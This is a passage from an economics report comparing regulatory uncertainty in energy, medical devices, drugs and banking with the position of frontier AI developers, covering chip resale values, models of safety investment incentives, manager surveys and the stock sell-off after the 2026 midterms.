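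The sulphur rule limited total emissions by capping permits, so later cuts offset some of the extra pollution from plants that waited. AI has no equivalent cap, so if a developer releases a poorly tested model while it waits for Congress, nobody else has to test more thoroughly to make up for it.

Power companies were not racing to release new products, so a plant that waited for a ruling did not risk losing customers to a rival with a better one. Gowrisankaran and colleagues did include rivalry in their model, but it could encourage a generator to install pollution controls, because doing so showed competitors that it intended to stay and might persuade them to close. The energy studies therefore support the claim that regulatory uncertainty delays investment in protections that depend on rules, but they cannot show whether AI developers would keep building more powerful models in the meantime.

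Plant closure is the main reason that early clarity increased pollution from coal, and closure seems unlikely among the largest AI companies. Judging by their spending plans, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta look more like the $250 million plant than the $50 million one. For such firms, early confirmation of a safety rule would mostly mean adopting protections sooner. A small developer, or a large one with a barely profitable product, could be closer to the $50 million plant. It might withhold a risky model while a costly rule was pending, then release it once Congress had rejected the rule.

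The penalties also differ. A coal generator without controls had to stop running once the mercury rule applied to it, so power companies had good reason to care whether the rule would survive. A large developer that ignores the Illinois Act faces only a fine it can easily afford, and it could keep selling its models. Confirming the Illinois audit duty early would therefore probably have a smaller effect.

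## Drugs, medical devices and banking: uncertain approval, prices and standards

A scrubber is worth little to a power company unless a rule requires it. Drug companies, device makers and banks, by contrast, face uncertain rules about the products they make their money from, so their position is closer to that of a developer deciding whether to build a new AI model. Does regulatory uncertainty hold back research and products that firms want to sell? And can a vague rule make firms more careful, because they stay well within a limit they can't locate exactly?

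### The first device of its kind

An American company cannot sell a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Devices differ so much that the FDA often has no written list of the evidence it wants. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

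Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, and the first device in a code spent 34% longer (7.2 months) under review than the first one submitted after its approval. Stern found no clear difference among later devices, so nearly all of the delay seems to fall on the first. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures. New drugs show the opposite pattern, and each later place in the order adds about 2% to review time. Drug trials follow standard phases, so the first drug for a disease raises fewer questions about procedure than the first device in a code.

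A seven-month delay matters to a pioneer that can expect only 3.8 years on the market before regulators approve a competitor's device. Stern estimated that tying up money for those seven months costs the company more than 7% of what it spends to bring a device to market.

The FDA might be slow with a pioneer because its reviewers do not understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what the application should contain. To separate these explanations, Stern studied devices that received a new product code even though their technology was familiar. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. From 1997 it gave some later models new codes for design changes such as a second electrode.

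Stern grouped heart devices into eight families by function. A device that was first in its code took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer to get through review, after allowing for whether the FDA had already approved something in the same family. Being first in the whole family added no measurable delay, which suggests that new technology matters little. However, with only eight families, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an extra delay of up to about ten months.

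The evidence on missing guidance is more direct. The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on which tests and trial results it will look for in a type of device. It published guidance for drug-eluting stents, which hold an artery open and release medicine, in 2008, after companies had submitted five stents and it had cleared four. Stern compared review times before and after the publication of four such documents.

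| Device | Months under review before guidance | Months under review after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Ablation catheters | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. The FDA may also write guidance for popular devices whose reviews would have become faster anyway, so Stern matched each device with two similar ones that never received guidance. The most cautious estimate was still a reduction of 6.1 months, or 41%. An agency can therefore remove a good deal of doubt about what a rule requires without making the rule easier to meet.

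Stern measured review times only for devices that won approval, so the study does not show how many products companies abandoned. Depending on the definition, small private firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers. This is consistent with firms short of money being unable to afford to go first, though the difference was only weakly significant under two of the three definitions and not significant under the third.

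*How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process* looks more directly at whether uncertainty keeps products from being developed. It examines nanomedicine, the medical use of extremely small particles, after the FDA released a report in 2007 on how it would approach the field. Research then moved into technical applications more slowly, especially on emerging topics, apparently because business activity weakened. This fits the evidence from elections for governor, in which uncertainty delayed investment in buildings and machines but did not hold back research.

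Evidence from Europe has been weaker. Until 2026, the claim that delays under the EU's device regulation reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. The review describes a new economic model in which patents keep running while a device waits for assessment. In that model, giving makers of the riskiest devices three more years of protection would raise their development effort for the European market by about 13%. This figure estimates the effect of delay, much of which would remain even if firms knew exactly how long the assessment would take.

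AI developers can release a model in the United States without an approval like the FDA's, and that may change which firms hold back when rules are unclear. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, some of the people interviewed argued that drug companies are more cautious than start-ups when the rules are unclear. They thought this made the field less responsible, because drug companies have stricter internal checks. The head of one start-up had been advised to avoid heavily regulated routes as far as possible. Small firms may therefore avoid products that need approval while pressing ahead with others. These are opinions from interviews, but they suggest that unclear AI rules could restrain the most careful developers and leave more of the market to the rest.

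The first audits under the Illinois Act will resemble the first device application in a product code, because neither developers nor auditors will have an earlier case to copy. A device maker can wait and learn from a competitor's application, but large AI developers can't because their main duties all begin on the same day. Stern's results suggest that guidance published well before that day would help them more than guidance published after several audits.

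### Lighter rules and the fear of lawsuits

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a less strict class. Firms knew which class applied before and after each move, so the study is evidence about the effect of lighter rules rather than clearer guidance. It suggests how much a rule's strictness can matter, and what keeps firms careful once a rule has gone.

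The FDA puts the riskiest devices in Class III, where companies generally need clinical evidence and spend an average of $75 million to win approval. In Class II, a company usually has to show that its device is similar to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Class I generally requires only registration. Companies find it hard to predict when the FDA will move a device to another class, so Rogers could compare devices that moved with similar ones that did not.

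After medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and many more firms entered the market. A move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, but the number of new entrants rose by 72% and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

Rogers found no significant increase in serious incidents after devices moved down to the lighter rules of Class II, and a significant fall after moves down to Class I. Rogers (2023), the earlier version of the paper, estimated that fall at 93% to 97% for hospitalisations and 49% to 69% for deaths in most of its comparisons.

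Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to liability. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements. When a device moved to Class I, they lost that defence and were more exposed to lawsuits from injured patients. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which fits this account, because a small firm can go bankrupt and leave most of a large claim unpaid. Rogers found no detectable change in safety from a later round of deregulation, which came after the legal defence had already gone.

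Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution pointed out in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that the FDA's injury database covered more kinds of report over time and included reports from manufacturers only from 1996, not long before many of the moves to Class I. With few reports of any kind in the earlier years, it is hard to tell whether injuries from the devices that moved were following the same trend as injuries from the others. The estimated fall of more than 90% in hospitalisations should therefore be treated with caution. Fiedler also doubted that moving other Class III devices would have the same effects, because the FDA had chosen unusual ones to move.

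These results apply only partly to frontier AI. Rogers found that lighter review worked best for mature devices, whose failures were well understood, and could raise risk for newer ones. Developers are still discovering how their most capable models fail. But the role of liability is relevant to any law that protects developers from lawsuits if they comply with it. If the required tests are weak, such a law could give a large developer less reason to be careful than it had before.

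In the 2023 version of Rogers's paper, the firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 1,000% after devices moved from Class III to Class II, while the most experienced firms increased theirs by about 50%. Firms that already know how the process works lose less time to it. In Rogers's simulation, narrowing this gap in delays could raise the number of new devices by up to 63%. The simulation is rough, but it suggests that a hard-to-understand process protects established firms from new competitors.

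### A lasting threat to drug prices

A company that wins approval for a drug still does not know what future governments will let it charge. Koijen, Philipson and Uhlig (2016), in *Financial Health Economics*, looked for the effect of this risk in share prices. Between 1961 and 2012, shares in American healthcare companies returned 4% to 6% a year more than standard financial models predicted. Investors normally demand a higher return for a risk they dislike, so the researchers concluded that these companies carried a risk the models left out. The size of the extra return depends on the model. In the simplest one, healthcare shares as a whole earned an extra 3.3% a year, although in the annual data this could be due to chance.

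Koijen and colleagues attributed the premium to the risk that government action would reduce profits, and they offered three pieces of evidence:

- In their annual reports for 2012, large healthcare companies used words about government and regulation about 25% more often than other large companies when describing the risks they faced. The gap was wider in 2006, before the debate over President Obama's health reform.
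- Healthcare shares fell sharply in 1992 and 1993 while the rest of the market rose. Bill Clinton was then proposing a health reform that included price controls. Around the main events of the campaign and the reform, healthcare companies lost an average of 23.6% relative to what the market's movements would have predicted.
- The companies whose shares moved most closely with the healthcare sector over about twenty years tended to lose more during those events. This links the sector's unexplained return to the threat of price controls.

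The evidence makes government risk a plausible cause of the premium. To estimate the effect on research, however, the researchers assumed that government risk accounts for the whole premium, which the evidence does not establish.

A higher required return has a large effect on drug research because drugs take a long time to pay off. If investors require 4% a year, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 today. If they require 9%, it is worth about $42, so a research project that costs $50 today is no longer worthwhile. Koijen and colleagues built a model of the American economy in which the government might at some point force medical prices down to the cost of production. They used it to calculate how much the country would have spent on medical R&D in 2010 if that risk had not existed since 1960.

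| Case | Medical R&D in 2010, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| The risk exists and investors demand extra return for it | 0.7% |
| The risk exists (20% chance per decade) but investors demand no extra return for bearing it | 1.1% |
| The risk exists (10% chance per decade) but investors demand no extra return for bearing it | 1.4% |
| No risk | 1.6% |

Removing the risk would have more than doubled medical R&D. The middle rows separate the effect of the expected loss of profit from the effect of investors' dislike of risk. Investors' dislike of risk accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in R&D if the chance of intervention was 10% per decade, and about half if it was 20%.

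In the studies of wind farms and of the simulated carbon tax, expected policy explained most of the effect and uncertainty much less. Uncertainty matters more here because a clampdown on medical prices would hit the whole industry at once, when a loss would hurt its investors most. The split between the two still depends on how likely a clampdown is assumed to have been. If the probability was 37.5% per decade, the expected loss alone would explain a premium of 5% a year. Koijen and colleagues rejected that probability because it would have given the industry less than a 10% chance of going fifty years without a clampdown, as it did.

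The threat to prices has no set date, so drug companies have little reason to delay investing. They do less research because capital costs them more. Uncertainty can therefore reduce a firm's investment even when it is too distant to make the firm wait.

This is compatible with the finding by Atanassov and colleagues that companies' R&D rises around close elections for governor, because that rise is a short-run change, whereas the threat to prices is lasting. Suppose a company would spend $100 million a year on research if it faced no threat to its prices. If the lasting threat reduces that to $44 million, as the figures of 0.7% and 1.6% imply, a rise of 4.6% in an election year brings it to $46 million, still far below $100 million.

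The two effects also differ in speed. The doubling of R&D in the model builds up over fifty years. The researchers roughly estimate that removing the risk for one year would have added only about $2.6 billion to R&D in 2010, around 2.5% of the total in their model. A study that compares one year with the next could easily miss an effect of that size.

Research may increase when uncertainty is brief, local and two-sided, but fall under a lasting national threat. An election for governor can help or hurt a company, which makes early research valuable as a growth option. The threat of price controls has no comparable upside for drug companies, because the best outcome is that prices stay as they are. Investors can protect themselves against one state's election by owning companies in other states, which is much harder when a national government threatens an entire industry. *Financial Health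 Economics* also cites an estimate that the Clinton plan may have cut R&D spending by about $1 billion, although Congress never passed it.

Nobody has measured a similar premium for AI companies. A threat of severe national rules might raise the cost of capital for a developer that depends on outside investors, leaving it less to spend on both capabilities and safety. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are less exposed because they can pay for much of their AI investment with profits from other businesses. The drug industry's experience also suggests that years of annual figures on AI investment might not reveal an effect that accumulates over decades.

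### Lending under an unwritten limit

Banks provide evidence on whether a vague rule makes firms more careful. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Congress required mortgage lenders to make sure that borrowers could repay. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed criteria for a "qualified mortgage", which would give the lender legal protection if the borrower sued. The criteria were likely to include a limit on the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes on debt payments, but the proposal did not specify the limit. In January 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over the work, set it at 43%.

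In the meantime, lenders guessed that the limit would fall between 36% and 43%. A household with an income of $6,000 a month would qualify with monthly debt payments of up to $2,160 under a 36% limit, or $2,580 under a 43% limit. A bank that lent to a household paying $2,400 did not know whether it would have legal protection for similar loans in future.

Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2015), in *Lending on hold*, estimated how much this doubt troubled each bank from what lenders told the regulators. They used a dictionary made for financial documents to calculate the share of words expressing uncertainty or a negative view in each of more than 2,500 public comments on the proposal, then matched the results to mortgage records.

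While the limit was undecided, loans in the doubtful range fell as a share of all mortgages, and loans to borrowers who spent less than 21% of their income on debt rose. Both trends reversed after the final rule. Banks whose letters were more uncertain or negative shifted their lending more. Among banks that sent a letter, a bank that scored one standard deviation above average on this measure reduced its loans in the doubtful range by 20% relative to its safest loans.

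These banks also made fewer loans in total, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which banks are compared. In the full sample, an increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty was associated with a fall of 1.57 standard deviations in monthly loans in the doubtful range. Among banks that had sent a letter, the fall was 0.15 standard deviations. Every bank that sent no letter has an uncertainty score of zero in the full sample, and most of the banks that sent one were large. The larger figure may therefore partly reflect differences between large and small banks.

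A high score might also mean that a bank was worried about the wider economy. To check this, Gissler and colleagues counted the mortgage disclosure lawsuits each bank had faced, using only cases that ended before 2004. Banks with more lawsuits had more to gain from legal protection, and cases that old should have little to do with a bank's prospects in 2011. These banks expressed more uncertainty in their letters and cut lending more.

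But a bank that attracts lawsuits might have disliked the new duty even if it had known the exact limit, so the check does not fully separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of strictness. Banks whose letters expressed uncertainty also lent less to borrowers with low debts. Uncertainty about the limit cannot easily explain that part of the fall in lending, because those loans would have met any limit that lenders expected.

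The published version, Gissler and colleagues (2016), is more cautious than the working paper. It calls the link between the rule-making and lower lending a correlation, and the evidence on individual banks suggestive. The letters cannot be used to tell whether a bank perceived more uncertainty than others or disliked uncertainty more. The article also considers other explanations, including the risk that the government-backed companies that buy mortgages would make banks buy back bad ones.

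Even so, the mix of loans changed as one would expect if an unclear limit made banks careful. Lenders could easily move towards safer borrowers, and they expected lawsuits if they misjudged the rule. The regulator then chose the highest limit that lenders had expected, so some borrowers in the doubtful range probably failed to get loans that the final rule would have protected. An AI developer could respond similarly to an unclear safety rule by releasing a model without the features most likely to break the rule.

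Elections also make banks cautious. Kara and Yook (2019), in *Policy Uncertainty and Bank Mortgage Credit*, studied mortgages that are too large for the government-backed companies to buy, so banks usually have to keep them. In the quarter when a bank's home state elected a governor, the bank reduced the volume of these loans by about 13% to 25%, and by more when the race was close. Banks also lent less in other states, so nervous borrowers at home are unlikely to have been the only cause. These findings support the theory that firms hold back most from investments they cannot easily undo.

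### Keeping the test secret

Regulators sometimes create uncertainty on purpose. Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much money large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses the results of this stress test to help set how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must have. It announces the details of the recession in advance, but for years it did not fully disclose the models it used to calculate the losses.

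In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed whether regulators should tell banks how they calculate losses in stress tests. In their model, banks that know the method can game the test by choosing investments whose risks the regulator underestimates, but secrecy may lead banks to avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing.

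Suppose a new type of loan would earn a bank 10 if it passes the regulator's test and cost it 30 if it fails. A bank that cannot see the regulator's model will make the loan only if it thinks the chance of passing is above 75%, so it will turn down a sound loan that it thinks has a 60% chance. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank will make every sound loan that passes, but also bad loans that the model wrongly rates as safe.

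Leitner and Williams showed that a regulator can reduce the excess caution while keeping its model secret by making the test easier to pass. In the example, an easier test might raise the sound loan's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, and the bank would then make the loan. But an easier test also lets through more bad loans. Revealing part of the model can be better when a shortage of capital would do little damage.

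Secrecy makes the bank careful only because the bank is sure the test will happen. If there were an even chance the regulator would cancel the test, the bank would make any loan with more than a 50% chance of passing, including the 60% loan it had turned down. Doubt about what a test contains can therefore increase caution, while doubt about whether anyone will enforce it reduces caution. The mortgage lenders were closer to the first case, since they knew a rule was coming but not what number it would contain. Generators facing the mercury standard doubted whether the rule would survive.

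The Federal Reserve has been disclosing more about how it stress-tests banks. In October 2025 it published its stress-test models for public comment and proposed to seek comments on major changes before using them. In February 2026 it decided to leave the capital requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027, which gave it time to consider the comments. This approach will make it easier for banks to predict their requirements and to game them.

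Governments that test AI models face a similar choice. If they publish their safety tests, a developer can train a model to pass them without making it safer. If they keep the tests secret, a developer may hold back a safe model for fear that it will fail. Secret tests will make developers more careful only if they face consequences for failing.

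## AI: what can be undone, what pays without a rule, and how firms have reacted

A coal plant cannot get its money back on a scrubber once it is installed. Whether an AI developer is in a similar position depends on how much of its spending on chips, data centres, staff and tests it could recover if the law changed unfavourably, and on how much safety work would earn if no law required it.

### What a developer can undo

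In the first worked example, a project cost 100, and the firm had no reason to wait once the bad outcome was worth just over 95. A developer that could recover that share of what it paid for its equipment could therefore invest without waiting for an undecided law to be settled.

AI chips have recently held their value well enough to make this plausible. Barkr's index of used-chip prices, which tracks given models over time, reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. Rental prices recovered too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the computing capacity due to open until August or September 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed contracts running into 2029 for chips from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

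These prices were set during a boom, though, whereas a developer hit by a strict law would be selling after bad news. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and the expertise to run them, so the likely buyers and sellers are largely the same companies. If a law made AI computing less profitable, most of them would want to sell at the same time. Some owners cannot sell their servers at all because their loan agreements forbid it, as *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found for CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale.

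Chips also lose value with age. Large technology companies write off servers over five or six years, and Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, starting in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. If the loss is spread evenly over six years, a chip that cost 100 is worth about 83 after one year. Its owner would get back 95 only if the chip had also earned 12 after running costs. Princeton CITP argues that second-hand prices do not support lives of five to six years, in which case the owner would fall further short of 95. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) is more optimistic about how long chips stay useful, since Google Cloud kept one model in service until nine years after its launch. But Zeoli accepts that chips earn most of their money early, which also makes it expensive to delay buying them.

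A developer can put its chips to other uses even if nobody will buy them. If a new law stopped it from training a large model, it could use the same chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. A developer can also move computing power set aside for safety back to products.

Renting computing power moves the risk to the supplier. CoreWeave, for example, got 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. When a customer's contract ends, the customer can stop paying, but CoreWeave still has the chips and the debt. A company that leases a data centre keeps some of the risk, because it must usually pay rent for years, but it doesn't own a building that it might struggle to sell.

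The table ranks the main kinds of spending from easiest to hardest to undo. Only the entry for chips is based on market prices. The others are judgements based on how each kind of spending works.

| Spending | What the firm can do if the law turns against it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing time | Use it for something else and let the contract lapse | Rent until the contract ends |
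| Researchers and testers | Move them to other projects | The cost of recruiting and training them |
| Chips it owns | Reassign them, or sell them if its lenders allow | Part of the price, and more if other owners are selling |
| Data centres | Fill them with other computing | Much of the construction cost if demand for computing has fallen |
| Completed training runs, test results and audit records | Nothing | Everything it spent |

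Spending that cannot be undone is worth delaying only if the firm might later regret it. General safety research keeps its value whichever law survives, though it may become less useful as models change. Methods and skills probably carry over to new models better than test results do, because developers have to run the tests again on each new model. Spending on audit records is still the best candidate for delay.

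The first view, that uncertain rules delay all irreversible investment, therefore applies least to safety researchers and the computing power they use. A developer can hire researchers and rent computing power, or move both from other teams, and reverse the decision later at a modest cost. If developers spend too little on general safety research, the more likely reason is that it does not earn them enough.

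### What safety earns without a rule

Customers will pay for some safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add with their own data, and finally compete for customers.

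More training means fewer accidents, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. An agency adds training until the next unit would cost as much as it saves, which happens when the total training behind its chatbot reaches:

N = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, β is how quickly they fall as training increases, A is how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise, and λ is the price of a unit of training. If the provider supplies part of this total, each agency adds only the rest.

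Competition makes each agency do more for safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because a safer agency takes customers from its rivals. With ten agencies, β equal to 1, and services halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, the model's formulas put the training behind each chatbot at twice the level that would maximise the industry's profits. But more competitors can also mean less safety, because each has less profit to protect. The same formulas put the training behind each chatbot a third lower with ten agencies than with two.

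The provider has a different problem, because it collects only part of the value of its safety training. Suppose extra training would save each of ten agencies $1 million, or $10 million in total. If the provider charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, it can collect only $5 million of that in higher fees, so it will not do the training if it costs $7 million. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided whether to do it. Fees based on usage make the problem worse, because they also discourage the agencies from using the model.

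Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly small errors and excludes catastrophic risk, the kind of harm that the frontier laws address. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that does not embarrass it, but has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, since most of the victims would not be its customers. The model therefore gives good reason to think that developers would keep working on everyday reliability through a long dispute in Congress, but not that they would keep working to prevent rare disasters.

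### When a weak rule reduces safety

A rule can also reduce what a provider earns from safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a specialist firm that adapts the provider's AI for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two firms agree how to split the revenue, the provider builds in some safety, and the specialist then adds more.

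To see how a rule can backfire, suppose that each point of safety in the finished product brings in $2 million, which the two companies split evenly. Either company can add points, and its cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number it adds, divided by 100. With no rule, each adds 50 points, because another point would cost it more than the $1 million it would earn. The table applies the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model to these figures.

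| Minimum safety required | Points the provider adds | Points the specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | $75 million | $75 million |
| Specialist must reach 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | $80 million | $16 million |
| Specialist must reach 120 | 10 | 110 | 120 | $119 million | $0 |
| Provider must reach 60 and specialist 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 | $84 million | $84 million |

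A minimum of 80 points for the specialist lowers safety, even though the product already had 100. The specialist now has to reach 80 even if the provider does nothing, and by doing nothing the provider saves $25 million and loses only $20 million in revenue. A minimum of 120 raises safety, but the provider adds just enough to stop the specialist from giving up. When the rule covers both companies, safety rises and both earn more than without a rule, because each gains from work that the other would not otherwise have done.

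Minimum standards never lower safety in Tsoy's model, unlike in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In their model, the provider receives a fixed share of revenue, so it gains nothing by saving the specialist money. Once the rule guarantees a certain level of safety, the provider's safety work would only save the specialist money, so the provider stops doing it. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider has done its safety training, and a provider that saves its customers money can charge them more. A minimum standard does not remove that incentive. Very strict standards can still do damage by making customers give up on AI or driving the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which the low fines in Illinois make doubtful.

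Which model fits better therefore depends partly on whether developers can charge more for safer AI. Laws that regulate only the businesses using AI are more likely to backfire than the state laws on frontier models, because the state laws apply to developers directly.

Neither model includes doubt about whether a rule will arrive. But in Tsoy's formula, an agency that had to choose its training before a law was settled would respond to the expected cost, so an even chance of a fine would have the same effect as a certain fine half as large. This fits the third view, that the threat of rules brings safety investment forward, although the expected penalty causes the effect and the doubt adds nothing to it. Laufer and colleagues' model suggests the opposite for a provider that expects a weak rule on its customers, since the provider would have less reason to build safety into its next AI model.

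### An experiment with managers

In August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, Lee, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail to test how firms respond to the prospect of AI regulation (*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, 2019). They randomly divided the managers into five roughly equal groups. One group read a general passage about AI in business. The other four groups each read about one of the following: a proposed federal law on AI, the plans of their own industry's regulator, existing laws such as those on negligence and discrimination, or California's new privacy law. All the managers then answered questions about what their companies would do in the following year.

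Managers who read about the proposed federal law planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes, a fall of about 16% from the average of 3.4. The fall was mostly among firms with annual revenue below $10 million. Reading about the industry's own regulator had no significant effect. Reading about existing laws reduced planned use at least as much as reading about the proposed one, which Lee and colleagues attributed to managers' uncertainty about how those laws apply to AI. But managers who read about negligence claims may also expect AI to cost more, so the experiment does not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of expecting strict rules.

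The managers did not plan to cut their total AI budgets significantly. Those who read about the proposed law put 3 percentage points more of the budget into planning an AI strategy, which received 14.6% on average, and put less into training staff and buying software. Reading any of the four passages about regulation led managers to rate safety and accidents as more important.

The fall in planned use supports the first view, and the greater concern about safety slightly supports the third. Neither result is much evidence about frontier developers. The managers worked for companies that use AI, they were describing plans, and the six budget categories offered to them did not include safety.

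### What share prices show

Investors have money at stake, so share prices may be more informative than stated plans. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), Yanhui Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Shen used software to sort the articles into themes, then matched the themes to categories of AI risk drawn up at MIT to produce daily measures of news about four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

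Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each kind of news. Only sensitivity to the misinformation category was consistently associated with higher returns. After allowing for standard influences on returns, the most sensitive fifth of shares outperformed the least sensitive fifth by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. Before those adjustments, the gap was 0.43% a month and could have been due to chance.

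Despite its name, the misinformation measure is based on a single theme about elections, government policy and AI regulation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen interprets a rise as a sign that AI policy has become clearer, and the extra return as compensation for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear. The companies that issued these shares also tended to grow their assets faster. If Shen is right, uncertain AI policy makes it more expensive for such companies to raise money, much as the threat of price controls seems to do for drug companies. That would support the first view, although the companies would invest less because capital costs more, not because they were waiting for news.

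The interpretation is open to question, because news about a new AI law can make policy both clearer and stricter. Unexpected changes in the measure also had almost no correlation with changes in the newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty, though that index covers far more than AI. Shen could not test whether investors care about the safety of AI systems, because none of the themes matched the MIT list's category for it.

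*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) measured how much companies talked about AI in calls with financial analysts. In the ten days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, shares in the companies that talked about AI most lagged shares in those that talked about it least by 1.84%. The gap was smaller when the largest companies were left out. Yanhui Shen, a different economist whose reading of such events is more favourable, counts the same order among those that made policy clearer. If it did, investors in AI companies apparently disliked the policy it clarified.

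Kris Shen also found that large companies with high exposure to AI earned an unexplained extra return of 0.67% to 0.99% a month, and attributed it to regulatory uncertainty. But investors may have wanted compensation for other AI risks, and a further test designed to allow for omitted risks mostly gave results that could be due to chance. The share-price studies give the first view modest support. They cannot test the second view, that uncertain rules hold back safety but not capabilities, because a share price reflects everything a company does.

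### The sell-off after the midterms

On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5%. This left it nearly 12% below its record of 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Many investors blamed the election, but several things could have caused the fall:

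- Voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to restrict data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American capacity expected to open in 2028.
- Investors feared that Congress would regulate AI itself more heavily.
- Interest rates had risen since late summer, making it harder for companies such as CoreWeave to borrow. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave reached a record.
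- Investors already doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off, and many of the shares had risen a great deal beforehand.
- Elon Musk had spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republicans, and shares in Tesla and SpaceX fell sharply as investors worried that Democrats would investigate Musk's companies.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) covers construction, borrowing and doubts about returns. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports fears about regulation and Musk.

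The timing is inconclusive. NPR reported that shares rose broadly on Wednesday, the day after the vote, whereas Reuters described a broad fall in technology shares that day. If NPR is right, any selling over the vote began a day after investors knew the result. The Nasdaq had also fallen roughly 7% from its record before Thursday's drop, so a good part of the decline came earlier.

The losses suggest that investors worried more about data centres and debt than about safety rules. Shares in chip makers and companies that rent out chips fell most. During Thursday's trading, Nvidia dropped 9% and CoreWeave 12%, while Amazon and Alphabet lost 2.5% and 2%. A law on testing frontier models would affect Alphabet, which develops them, more directly than a chip maker.

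Even a fall in share price caused entirely by politics would mostly reflect bad news rather than uncertainty. Such a fall usually means that investors expect lower profits, whereas uncertainty alone can raise the value of a company's opportunity to invest, as the first worked example showed.

Companies' own plans are better evidence of a reaction. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) quoted Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, as saying that every large cloud company was now considering whether to build outside the United States as a hedge. The analyst Dan Ives expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned American AI data centres to be cancelled, but he still thought the big technology companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, with growth peaking that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

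If companies cancel or move data centres, that would be evidence against the simplest form of the second view, in which rivalry keeps capability investment going regardless of the rules. It would support the first view only if the companies were waiting to learn the rules. A company that builds elsewhere because it expects a refusal is responding to expected strictness rather than to uncertainty.

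### Surveys and postponed laws

Businesses often tell pollsters that uncertain rules are holding back AI. Legal IT Insider's *Dentons report* describes a survey of 450 business leaders in Britain, Ireland and the Middle East, in which 69% said they were delaying important AI investment decisions. Dentons, a law firm that sells advice on AI regulation, published the survey on 4 November 2024 (Jones, 2024, *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty*). The firm benefits if companies see the rules as a problem. The leaders said they were delaying because they expected more regulation, so their answers concern how strict the rules will be as much as how uncertain they are. And 63% of them had no formal plan for AI, so it is hard to know what some of them would otherwise have bought.

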